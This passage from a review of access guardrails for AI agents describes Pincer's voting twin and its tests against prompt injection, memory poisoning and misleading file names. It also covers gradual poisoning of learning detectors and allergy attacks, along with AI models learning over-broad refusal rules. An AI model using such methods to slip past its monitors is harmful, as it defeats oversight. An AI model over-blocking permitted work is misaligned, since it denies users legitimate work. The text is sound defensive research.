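| `/shared-code/return2025-corrected.txt`, planted by the attacker | `c83f/1a6e` |

The twin can see that earlier tax tasks used the folder `4be1` and that this folder contains the new return but not the planted file. It can't see that the planted file's name resembles that of a tax return.

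An ordinary hash function also turns names into codes, but it has no secret key, so `taxes` would have the same code on every computer. A language model might recognise the hashes of common words from its training data. Rathee and colleagues think inode numbers might work about as well in practice. They chose a pseudorandom function because it let them prove something about every efficient decision procedure, without guessing what a particular model has learned.

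Their definition compares two situations. In one, Pincer converts the real names into codes. In the other, someone has already replaced each name with a random string, always using the same string for the same name, and Pincer converts those strings. For any efficient decision procedure *D*, the definition requires that

|Pr[*D* grants with the real names] − Pr[*D* grants with the random strings]| ≤ negl(*λ*),

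where negl(*λ*) is a quantity that becomes vanishingly small as the security parameter *λ* grows. The meaning of a name therefore has practically no effect on the decision. The paper calls information that meets this condition "advantage-agnostic".

Repetition stays visible under this condition because the random strings repeat wherever the names do. If the attacker calls the planted file `w2.txt`, the twin receives `c83f/90c7`, and `90c7` matches a file that the user's tax tasks have used before. The folder is still different, so the twin could refuse on that basis, but the definition doesn't guarantee that it will.

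Hiding names also removes accurate clues. Most files called `secrets.env` do contain secrets, but the twin sees only a code that looks like any other. Names in the prompts aren't replaced with codes, so when a user mentions a new file by name, the twin can't match that name to the code in the request. Pincer recovers some of this lost information by having the twin decide more than once.

### Three votes

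The twin votes three times on each request, and Pincer grants access only if all three votes are in favour. Each vote uses the user's prompts and permissions, the coded access record and the coded path of the requested file. The second and third votes also use other material.

| Vote | Additional material | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| *v*₁ | None | A decision that text written by an attacker can't influence |
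| *v*₂ | The file's contents, the worker's reason and earlier requests in the session | Rules that depend on what the file contains |
| *v*₃ | A policy written at the start of the session | Noticing when the work has moved beyond the original task |

A rule such as "open a file only if it contains no secrets" needs the second vote, because the first is made without the file's contents. But both the contents and the worker's stated reason may include instructions that an attacker wrote for the twin. If these instructions change the second vote, the first vote can still block access.

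The third vote deals with tasks that grow. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to review a list of changes and apply the pending ones to a program. The list contains an extra job that the user never asked for, and each new request seems to follow naturally from the last. For a fixed comparison, the twin writes a policy as soon as it receives the session's first prompt. The policy states which paths the worker should be able to read or write and where it may create files, and denies everything else. The twin treats the policy as a suggestion so that a legitimate task can still develop.

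The twin writes the policy from the real file names, which Pincer converts into codes only afterwards, so a misleading name can influence the policy. Rathee and colleagues accept this because real names contain useful information. They report that using them reduced the attack success rate from 40 to 20 per cent, but don't specify which tests these figures come from. The policy has a separate vote, which limits the harm because a bad policy can't overrule a refusal in the first vote.

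### What grant integrity covers

Rathee and colleagues call their main guarantee "grant integrity". Let *t* be the trusted material from the user, *a* the coded paths, *u* the remaining untrusted material, such as file contents, and *r* the random choices that the model makes. A decision procedure *D* has grant integrity if

*D*(*t*, *a*, *u*; *r*) = grant ⇒ *D*(*t*, *a*, ⊥; *r*) = grant for every *r*,

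where ⊥ means that the untrusted material is empty. In words, the untrusted material never turns a refusal into a grant.

The final decision is *v*₁ ∧ *v*₂ ∧ *v*₃, so access is granted only if the first vote, which uses only *t* and *a*, is yes. Text in a file therefore cannot open a resource that the first vote denies. If a single vote used all the inputs, one successful injection could be enough to open it.

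The theorem doesn't guarantee that the first vote is right, because that vote is a language model's judgement and the model may approve a forbidden file even without an attacker. The paper leaves such errors out of its threat model and also assumes that the user makes safe decisions. It treats the access record as safe once names are replaced with codes, but if an attacker gets the agent to open a file repeatedly, the coded record will still show the repetition. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent can do useful work. A guardrail that refused every request would satisfy its condition, which only restricts grants.

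Pincer comes close to meeting Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor check every access, because the kernel checks every attempt to open a file. It falls well short of his requirement that the monitor be small enough to analyse and test fully, because nobody can do that for the language model that makes its decisions.

### The web shop under Pincer

Suppose the web shop's team has used Pincer for a few months, and a developer asks the agent to change the shop's colours. The record shows that earlier colour changes used `config/app-settings.yaml`, so the first and third votes would probably approve access to it. Only the second vote takes account of the database password in the file. If it refuses, the agent can't change the colours. If it approves, the agent can also read the password, because Pincer grants access to whole files.

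A request for `docs/shipping-notes.txt`, which contains the delivery key, also looks ordinary from the record when the agent is working on the shipping pages, and nothing about the folder suggests a secret. The language model casting the second vote may still recognise the key in an ordinary sentence, where ClawGuard's text patterns would miss it. This would improve on the guardrails that need somebody to list the file. However, the protection comes from the one vote that file contents can influence directly, and grant integrity adds nothing once the first vote has approved the request.

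Checking the contents can also compromise privacy. If an outside company runs the twin's model, the check sends the password off the machine, even when the twin denies access.

Pincer handles renamed files better than HARD does. If the team renames `config/secrets.env`, the agent has no access to it under the new name until the twin grants it. The twin would receive an unfamiliar code in a familiar folder and would have to decide whether the task needs the file.

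### Tests with two simulated users

Existing benchmarks don't provide users with a history, so Rathee and colleagues used two Claude models to generate two synthetic users for testing Pincer, a software developer and a lawyer who defends civil cases (the "litigator"). For each user, the models generated a set of files, rules about access, and a series of past prompts with the files each one needed. For example, the developer's rules cover shared secrets and access between projects, and the litigator's cover confidentiality between lawyer and client.

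| | Developer | Litigator |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 33 | 95 |
| Past prompts | 40 | 60 |
| Attack samples | 66 | 72 |
| Benign samples | 81 | 80 |
| Model for worker and twin | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Muse Spark 1.2 |

Each sample contains a new prompt and one request to watch. In an attack sample, the request is for a file that the attacker wants the agent to open. In a benign sample, it is for the file that matters most to the task.

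The largest group of attacks, 25 for the developer and 40 for the litigator, puts instructions where the guardrail may read them, such as in a file. Others put instructions in the worker's stated reason or try to plant a false authorisation in the guardrail's memory. The rest use misleading names that give secret contents an ordinary file name or make a file look as if it belongs to a different project.

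The researchers compared Pincer with other guardrails that also decide on individual files. Static-Judge is a language model with general safety instructions. It receives the file's name, its contents and the worker's reason, but no history. Dynamic-Judge receives the whole history and keeps its own notes, which an attacker's text can influence. Conseca+ is a version of Conseca that also uses the history to write its policy. In Conseca-Gemini+, a language model, rather than ordinary code, applies the policy. Pincer-P2 is a variant of Pincer that also considers the session policy in the second vote.

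The worker sometimes ignored the attack or never got as far as requesting the file. The table therefore gives conditional rates, which count only samples in which the worker made the watched request.

| Guardrail | Attack success, developer (%) | Attack success, litigator (%) | Benign grants, developer (%) | Benign grants, litigator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static-Judge | 48.9 | 30.9 | 98.1 | 93.7 |
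| Dynamic-Judge | 61.9 | 32.6 | 98.1 | 96.2 |
| Conseca+ | 63.5 | 16.0 | 91.3 | 98.1 |
| Conseca-Gemini+ | 59.8 | 18.2 | 94.8 | 96.9 |
| Pincer | 28.4 | 8.1 | 89.7 | 90.9 |
| Pincer-P2 | 32.2 | 9.7 | 92.9 | 89.5 |

Pincer let through the fewest attacks on both users, about half as many as the next best type of guardrail. It still granted more than a quarter of the forbidden requests on the developer's files, which is a lot for a guardrail meant to protect credentials.

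The rates are uncertain because the samples are few, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Even if the worker made the request in all 66 of the developer's attack samples, a measured rate of 28.4 per cent would fit a true rate from about 19 to 40 per cent. The difference between the two users is also hard to interpret, because each user had a different model. Muse Spark may be better at this than Haiku, or the litigator's attacks may have been easier to recognise.

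### Why history made one judge worse

Surprisingly, the simpler judge that had information about the user's habits, Dynamic-Judge, allowed more attacks than the one that didn't, Static-Judge. The gap was 13.0 points on the developer's files but only 1.7 points on the litigator's, a difference of about one attack out of 72.

A user's history clearly helps when there is no attacker. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data they would let an AI assistant share in various situations. They then had a language model predict each person's answers, partly using the answers of similar people. Without a person's earlier decisions, the model was right 66.9 per cent of the time and wrongly predicted permission in 30.6 per cent of the cases where the person had refused. With decisions from one to four earlier queries,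 accuracy rose to 77.7 per cent. With the full history, accuracy reached 85.1 per cent and the rate of wrongly predicted permission fell to 15.2 per cent.

In the same study, participants split almost evenly over data such as account credentials, where they disagreed most, so other people's choices are a poor guide to the most sensitive cases. The model also tended to follow recommendations from similar users even when they were wrong. A false entry in a guardrail's history might be just as influential.

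In Pincer's tests, Dynamic-Judge differs from Static-Judge in having both the user's access history and a memory that an attacker can write to. Nine of the developer's 66 attacks targeted such a memory. If all nine had succeeded against Dynamic-Judge and none against Static-Judge, they alone would have produced a gap of 13.6 points. The litigator's attacks also included nine of this kind, but the gap there was tiny, so either Muse Spark resisted them better or the history helped enough to offset the damage.

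The results for Conseca+ suggest that a writable memory is only part of the explanation. Conseca+ writes its policy before the worker starts, so the worker's requests can't alter it, yet it allowed 63.5 per cent of the attacks on the developer's files. It relies on plain file names and never reads the requested file, so it can't detect a secret under an ordinary name. On the litigator's files, however, it allowed about half as many attacks as the judge without history.

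The evidence therefore shows that adding history without protecting it can cancel the benefit, at least with one of the two models, but not that history itself is harmful. To separate the causes, the researchers would have to test one judge with only the history and another with only its own memory.

It is also unclear how much of Pincer's advantage comes from hiding names, because Pincer protects its history and adds votes at the same time. The best evidence that hiding names helps is that, for both users, Pincer's lead was most striking on files made to look as if they came from another project, the attack in which it should help most. But there were only eight such samples for the developer and five for the litigator, and the paper doesn't report a test of Pincer with the names left visible.

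### Tokens, refusals and other limits

Pincer is expensive to run. The other guardrails used about two to five times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and companies charge for) as the same agent without a guardrail, and Pincer's overhead was two to three times higher again. About half of Pincer's cost comes from the twin's reasoning, because the twin goes through the whole history again for each request. The request tool also handles only one file at a time, so a worker that needs five files has to stop five times.

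Rathee and colleagues expect to reduce this by condensing the history into standing policies, grouping requests, and approving the usual files for familiar tasks in advance. They have not yet tested these savings. Approving files in advance would bring back a list of paths for part of the work, though the twin would write the list.

Pincer also refuses about one legitimate request in ten, compared with about one in fifty for the two simpler judges on the developer's files. Requiring three votes probably contributes to this. If the votes made mistakes independently, each would have to approve about 96.5 per cent of legitimate requests for all three to approve 89.7 per cent. The effect on whole tasks could be larger, because the tests covered only the most important file in each task. If an agent needed five files and each request independently had an 89.7 per cent chance of approval, it would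 get all five 58 per cent of the time. Pincer can pass a request to the user when the twin keeps refusing something the worker needs, but the user then has to answer permission prompts again.

The twin's task may be easier or harder with synthetic data than with real data. A real user's history is longer and less consistent than 40 or 60 generated prompts, and it includes abandoned projects and permissions that the user regrets. The tests were also too short to show whether the twin's mistakes accumulate in the record and affect later decisions.

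Finally, the implementation controls only files. For web services and cloud resources, Rathee and colleagues suggest capabilities, which are credentials that each grant a specific right, but they have not built this. The web shop would still need a separate guardrail to control where its agent can send the files that the twin lets it read.

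## Poisoning and over-blocking in guardrails that learn

Pincer's tests were too short to show what an attacker could do to a guardrail's record by working slowly. Network security researchers studied that problem in the 2000s. Operators had begun to train detectors on recent traffic, so anyone who could send traffic could influence the training.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) classifies attacks on learning systems partly by their aim. An integrity attack teaches the system to accept something harmful. An availability attack causes so many errors that people can't use the system, for example by making it reject legitimate activity. In a guardrail for agents, the first would cause false allows and the second would cause false blocks. A defence against false allows can make false blocks easier to cause.

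### How extra traffic shifted a detector

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) attacked and then repaired a detector for denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a victim with traffic. The detector was designed for backbone networks, which carry traffic over long distances. They used six months of 2004 measurements from Abilene, a US research network with 12 hubs and 144 flows, one for each pair of entry and exit points.

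Every five minutes, the detector receives the volume of traffic on each link. Many of these volumes rise and fall together, for instance between weekdays and weekends. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation (four on Abilene). The detector subtracts the part of each measurement that fits these patterns, leaving a remainder *r*, and raises an alarm if ‖*r*‖² exceeds a threshold. A flood on one flow usually leaves a large remainder because it doesn't fit the normal patterns.

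Traffic changes over time, so the operator retrains the detector each week on the previous week's data, after removing everything the detector flagged. The attacker exploits this by adding extra traffic, before the flood, to the flow that the flood will use. PCA finds the directions in which traffic varies most. If the extra traffic makes that flow vary enough, one of the four patterns shifts towards it, and the detector then treats much of the flood as normal variation.

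| Preparation before the flood | Floods that the detector missed |
|---|---|
| None | 3.67% |
| One week, with traffic on the flow's links up 10% on average | 28% |
| Three weeks, growing 5% a week | 50% |
| Three weeks, growing 15% a week | Over 70% |

The 28 per cent figure is for an attacker who knew only the traffic at one entry point. An attacker with unrealistic knowledge of all present and future traffic reached 38 per cent with the same increase. With a 20 per cent increase, even the less informed attacker made the detector little better than random guessing. An attacker who failed could try again five minutes later, but each failure would raise an alarm.

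Rubinstein and colleagues call the gradual version a "Boiling Frog" attack, after the folk tale about a frog that doesn't notice the water getting hotter. When the traffic grew by 1, 2 or 5 per cent a week, the detector removed only about 5 per cent of the added traffic from its training data. At 15 per cent a week, it removed much more at first, but after a month the rate had fallen to about the same level. Cleaning the data failed because each week's detector filtered the training data for the next. Once some of the added traffic stayed in that data, the next detector let more through.

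The experiments on gradual attacks used simulated traffic because the real traffic drifted so much that the detector performed inconsistently from week to week, even without an attacker. The simulated traffic didn't drift, which should have made detection easier. On a real network, the detector would also have to distinguish poisoning from ordinary change, which Rubinstein and colleagues consider difficult. The exact rates are therefore weak evidence about other networks, but the feedback loop would exist wherever a detector selects its own training data.

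Some guardrails for agents have a similar loop. RATION, for example, raises a behavioural threshold by half each time an agent exceeds it, so repeated activity changes what counts as normal. Agents can also be poisoned faster, because many keep written notes for later tasks and a single false note may be enough. In HARD's tests, most attacks planted in memory succeeded against an agent with no added defence. One response is Pincer's protected history, which lets the twin cast its first vote without reading notes that an attacker could have written.

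### A measure of variation that resists outliers

An obvious repair would be to let the detector use more than four patterns, but Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, had already found that this didn't protect it. ANTIDOTE instead changes how the detector measures variation. Ordinary PCA uses the standard deviation, which a few extreme values can greatly increase. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation:

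MAD = 1.486 × median |*rᵢ* − median(*r*)|.

The constant makes the result comparable with a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution.

The five readings 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 have a standard deviation of 1.6 and a median absolute deviation (MAD) of 1.5, using the standard scaling factor of 1.4826. If an attacker changes the last reading to 100, the standard deviation rises to 39.6. The MAD stays at 1.5 because the median is still 12, and the distances from it, now 2, 1, 0, 1 and 88, still have a median of 1.

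ANTIDOTE also sets its alarm threshold using medians. The original threshold was based on a normal distribution of remainders, but large remainders were more common than that distribution predicts. Rubinstein and colleagues therefore fitted a Laplace distribution, in which extreme values are more likely.

On clean data, the repaired detector, ANTIDOTE, performed about as well as the original. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, reports that a 10 per cent increase in traffic made the original much worse at separating attacks from normal traffic but only slightly affected ANTIDOTE. ANTIDOTE also rejected more of the poisoned training data than the original did.

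However, a median helps only when most of the data is genuine. An attacker who controls three of the five readings above can move the median to 100. One customer supplies only a small part of the traffic on a backbone network, but the record of who opened `config/secrets.env` might contain only a dozen entries, and a single compromised agent could have made most of them. A guardrail that learns about each file separately therefore gains much less from a median than ANTIDOTE does.

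Other detectors differ in how easily an attacker can poison them. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* studies a detector that compares new activity with the centre of past activity. Its bounds show that poisoning works if the attacker is unconstrained, but can be made arbitrarily difficult by constraints, which include limited control over the traffic and a cap on false alarms. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tested neural-network detectors for industrial control systems, and their results suggest that these are more robust to poisoning.

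### How fast a guardrail should become familiar with a file

Slower learning seems a natural defence against poisoning. To see what it costs, consider a guardrail that gives each file a familiarity score, starting at 0. Each access closes a fixed share *a* of the gap between the score and 1, so after *n* accesses the score is

*f*(*n*) = 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ.

The guardrail prompts a person about each access until the score reaches 0.5, then treats the file as ordinary. Reaching 0.5 takes ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *a*) accesses, rounded up.

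| Learning rate *a* | Accesses needed | Developer who needs the file twice a week | Agent that opens the file once a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14 | 7 weeks | 14 minutes |
| 0.01 | 69 | About 35 weeks | 69 minutes |

Lowering the rate from 0.05 to 0.01 makes both the attacker and the honest developer wait for about five times as many accesses, but the honest developer loses far more calendar time. Raising the threshold has the same drawback. At a threshold of 0.9 and a rate of 0.05, the file needs 45 accesses instead of 14.

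The guardrail could count at most one access to each file per day. An attacker's agent would then need 14 days at the faster rate, while the developer, who uses the file only occasionally, would still need seven weeks. The guardrail should also count only approved accesses, because otherwise an agent could make a file familiar by repeatedly requesting it. Neither measure stops an attacker who can wait two weeks and get approvals, and the attackers in the ANTIDOTE experiments needed only three weeks to do serious damage.

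The model can also fail without an attacker. After 14 legitimate colour changes in the web shop, the guardrail would stop asking about `config/app-settings.yaml`, even though that file also contains the database password.

### Allergy attacks

An attacker can also train a defence to block legitimate work. Some of the earliest evidence comes from systems built to stop worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. In these systems, a signature generator picks out traffic that looks like a worm's, extracts a pattern from it, and passes the pattern to a filter that blocks whatever matches. This can be much faster than having a person write the rule.

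Chung and Mok (2006) showed in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* that an attacker could turn an automatic signature generator against the network it protected. In what they called an "allergy attack", the attacker gets the generator to wrongly classify traffic resembling ordinary requests as a worm's, and the generator then writes a rule that blocks those ordinary requests. According to Huang and colleagues, Chung and Mok developed a version for the Autograph generator that could cut off access to a particular service.

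The usual suggestion is to test each new rule on a sample of normal traffic before using it. In a follow-up paper, Chung and Mok argued that this doesn't work if the normal traffic has certain features that are common in practice, and presented two allergy attacks that such a test can't stop. A sample may well miss legitimate activity that is rare or new. In the web shop, a sample of last month's tasks would not include the first order sent through a delivery company that the shop starts using next month.

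HARD is exposed to this kind of attack because it doesn't test its rules on harmless tasks. An attacker who caused a leak of `config/app-settings.yaml` in a run that HARD learned from might get the whole file blocked. A test on harmless tasks would probably catch this mistake, since colour changes are common. Chung and Mok's second paper gives reason to doubt that such tests would catch every rule an attacker had planned carefully.

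An experiment with the spam filter SpamBayes shows how little poisoned data may be needed. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. If an attacker sends messages full of ordinary words and the filter learns from them as spam, it becomes more likely to flag legitimate messages containing those words. Nelson found that adding 101 such messages to 10,000 others made the filter unusable. The attacker might want this because a user who loses enough real mail will turn the filter off and receive the spam. The reports that Zhong and colleagues collected suggest that strict guardrails can likewise lead users of coding agents to turn them off.

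Huang and colleagues explain that a few extra messages barely change the score of a word that is common in legitimate mail, because its count is already large, but can easily shift the score of a rare word. One rare word seldom matters, but an attacker can change the scores of thousands at once, and most legitimate messages contain a few of them. The same may be true of files in a project. A few planted observations could dominate the record of a settings file that the team opens twice a year, though they would hardly change the record of the shop's home page.

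The same paper notes that an attacker can poison a filter only with data the filter will accept. It is easier to trick users into marking an odd legitimate message as spam than into marking spam as legitimate, so the researchers chose an availability attack on SpamBayes. A similar asymmetry probably applies to guardrails. HARD learns from successful attacks, so attacks falsely recorded as successful would make it too strict. Taneja and Weber's trust ledger relaxes its checks after clean approvals, so a series of harmless-looking actions would make it too permissive.

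### Learning that can only tighten the boundary

*Governed Individuation* addresses poisoning by letting an agent restrict its own permissions without approval, while only the operator can extend them. Qin and colleagues store the agent's purpose, prohibitions and ceiling of permitted effects in a fixed record called the seed. Each time the agent starts, the system computes a digest of the seed, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. The agent's memory, skills and model weights are outside the seed and can change freely.

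The operator must digitally sign any change that widens the permissions. The signature covers the old digest, the old and new seeds, the reason, the time and a one-time number, so nobody can reuse it for another change. A change that adds one permission needs a signature even if it removes ten others. The same rule covers the monitor that predicts the effects of actions, since a more lenient monitor could widen access without any change to the ceiling.

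The main theorem gives a bound on the probability that the agent ever exceeds its ceiling. As before, let *L* be the ceiling, and let *Eₜ* be the actual effects of action *t*. Over a run of *n* actions,

Pr[*Eₜ* ⊈ *L* for some *t* ≤ *n*] ≤ *δ*_A(*n*) + *δ*_impl + *δ*_hash.

*δ*_A(*n*) is the probability that the monitor overlooks an effect at least once in the run. *δ*_impl is the probability that something bypasses the gate, and *δ*_hash is the probability that someone forges a signature or substitutes a different seed without changing the digest. If none of these happens, every action the gate allows stays within the ceiling, so the probability of exceeding the ceiling is at most the sum of the three probabilities.

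The right-hand side does not depend on what the agent has learned. A poisoned memory can make the agent propose more harmful actions, but each proposal must still pass the same gate.

The theorem assumes that the learned parts of the agent can't write to the seed, the ceiling, the stored signatures or the gate's code, and that every action passes through the gate. The bound also depends on how often the monitor misses an effect. If it misses one in at most one action in a million, *δ*_A is no more than 1 per cent over 10,000 actions. With a monitor like the static path check in the four-monitor test, which allowed a quarter of the attempts, the bound would guarantee very little against a persistent attacker.

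Qin and colleagues describe their result as reducing the safety of a learning agent to the soundness of a fixed monitor. The result doesn't cover guardrails that learn, which are the ones the ANTIDOTE experiments give reason to worry about. If a familiarity score decides whether `config/app-settings.yaml` counts as secret, the monitor itself is learning, and poisoning can increase *δ*_A. Designers could keep the guarantee by letting the score mark files as secret but never unmark them. However, this would remove the main benefit of familiarity, which is that the guardrail asks fewer questions over time.

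The backbone detector would have a similar problem under this rule, because it could lower its alarm threshold automatically but would need a signature to raise it. Normal traffic growth would then cause more and more alarms until the operator signed. Since attacks are rare, almost all the extra alarms would be false. An operator who receives many requests may also start to sign them without much thought, as users do with permission prompts, so a signature would show who approved a change but not that the change was wise.

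### Why the bound allows over-blocking

The theorem limits only how often the agent exceeds its ceiling, so it would also hold for a gate that refused everything, as would Pincer's grant integrity. Qin and colleagues state that unnecessary caution reduces competence but does not affect their guarantee.

If a guardrail can add learned restrictions without a signature but needs one to remove them, mistaken restrictions will accumulate. Suppose that a file the agent needs has a 1 per cent chance each week of being blocked by mistake, and that nobody signs to unblock it. The probability that the file is blocked after *n* weeks is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, the same formula as in the familiarity model. It reaches 41 per cent after a year and passes 50 per cent in week 69. An allergy attack would speed this up. One-way learning prevents an attacker from teaching the guardrail to grant new access, but the attacker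 can still teach it to refuse access, and each block lasts until a person removes it.

The operator could limit the damage by having learned restrictions expire automatically, for example after a month, unless someone confirms them. But an attacker could then wait for a correct restriction to expire, so the operator would have to decide which files are too sensitive for automatic expiry.

### Learned caution in small and large models

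*Governed Individuation* tests a milder kind of learning, which changes what the agent proposes but not the gate. The agent chose between actions, some of them forbidden, mostly in scenarios about a robot. After a series of refusals, the model wrote a one-sentence principle based on the record of them, then consulted that principle on tasks with forbidden actions it had not seen before. The table gives the share of choices that were forbidden.

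| Model | No memory | Learned principle | Principle learned from shuffled reasons | Principle from another domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.43 |

The learned principle reduced forbidden choices in all three models, but with only seven unseen tasks per model, none of the reductions was statistically significant in a task-by-task comparison. Shuffling the reasons for the refusals, so that they no longer matched the tasks, worked equally well or better. Qin and colleagues conclude that the models had mostly learned to avoid the kinds of action that the gate had refused, without learning a precise rule. This conclusion may not hold everywhere, because in a version with software tasks, Mistral's forbidden choices fell from 0.14 to zero with the real reasons but not with the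 shuffled ones.

General avoidance makes over-blocking likely. One principle that Qwen wrote for the software tasks warned against actions that "compromise integrity, security, compliance, or transparency". An agent that followed it could easily refuse to touch the web shop's settings file. If agents learn almost as much from inaccurate reasons as from accurate ones, an attacker might also be able to make an agent overly cautious by sending it false refusals, though the researchers didn't test such an attack.

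The researchers tested over-blocking directly by pairing each forbidden action with a similar-looking permitted one, such as reading a public configuration file instead of a production secret. They predicted beforehand that the learned principle would distinguish the two better than a generic instruction to be cautious, but this prediction failed. With the learned principle, Mistral-7B chose the forbidden action at a rate of 0.11, compared with 0.86 without memory. But it also needlessly deferred on permitted actions at a rate of 0.26, compared with 0.00 under the generic caution. For Qwen and Phi, the principle and the generic caution did not differ statistically on either measure.

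Two frontier models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, chose no forbidden actions and deferred on no permitted ones, whichever instructions they had and even when they had none. Qin and colleagues infer that learned caution was unnecessary for these models on this test. The test was too easy for these models, so it doesn't show whether learning would make them over-cautious on harder tasks.

A model that chooses well between two actions can still write rules that block far too much, as GPT-5.5 did when it wrote the updates for HARD.
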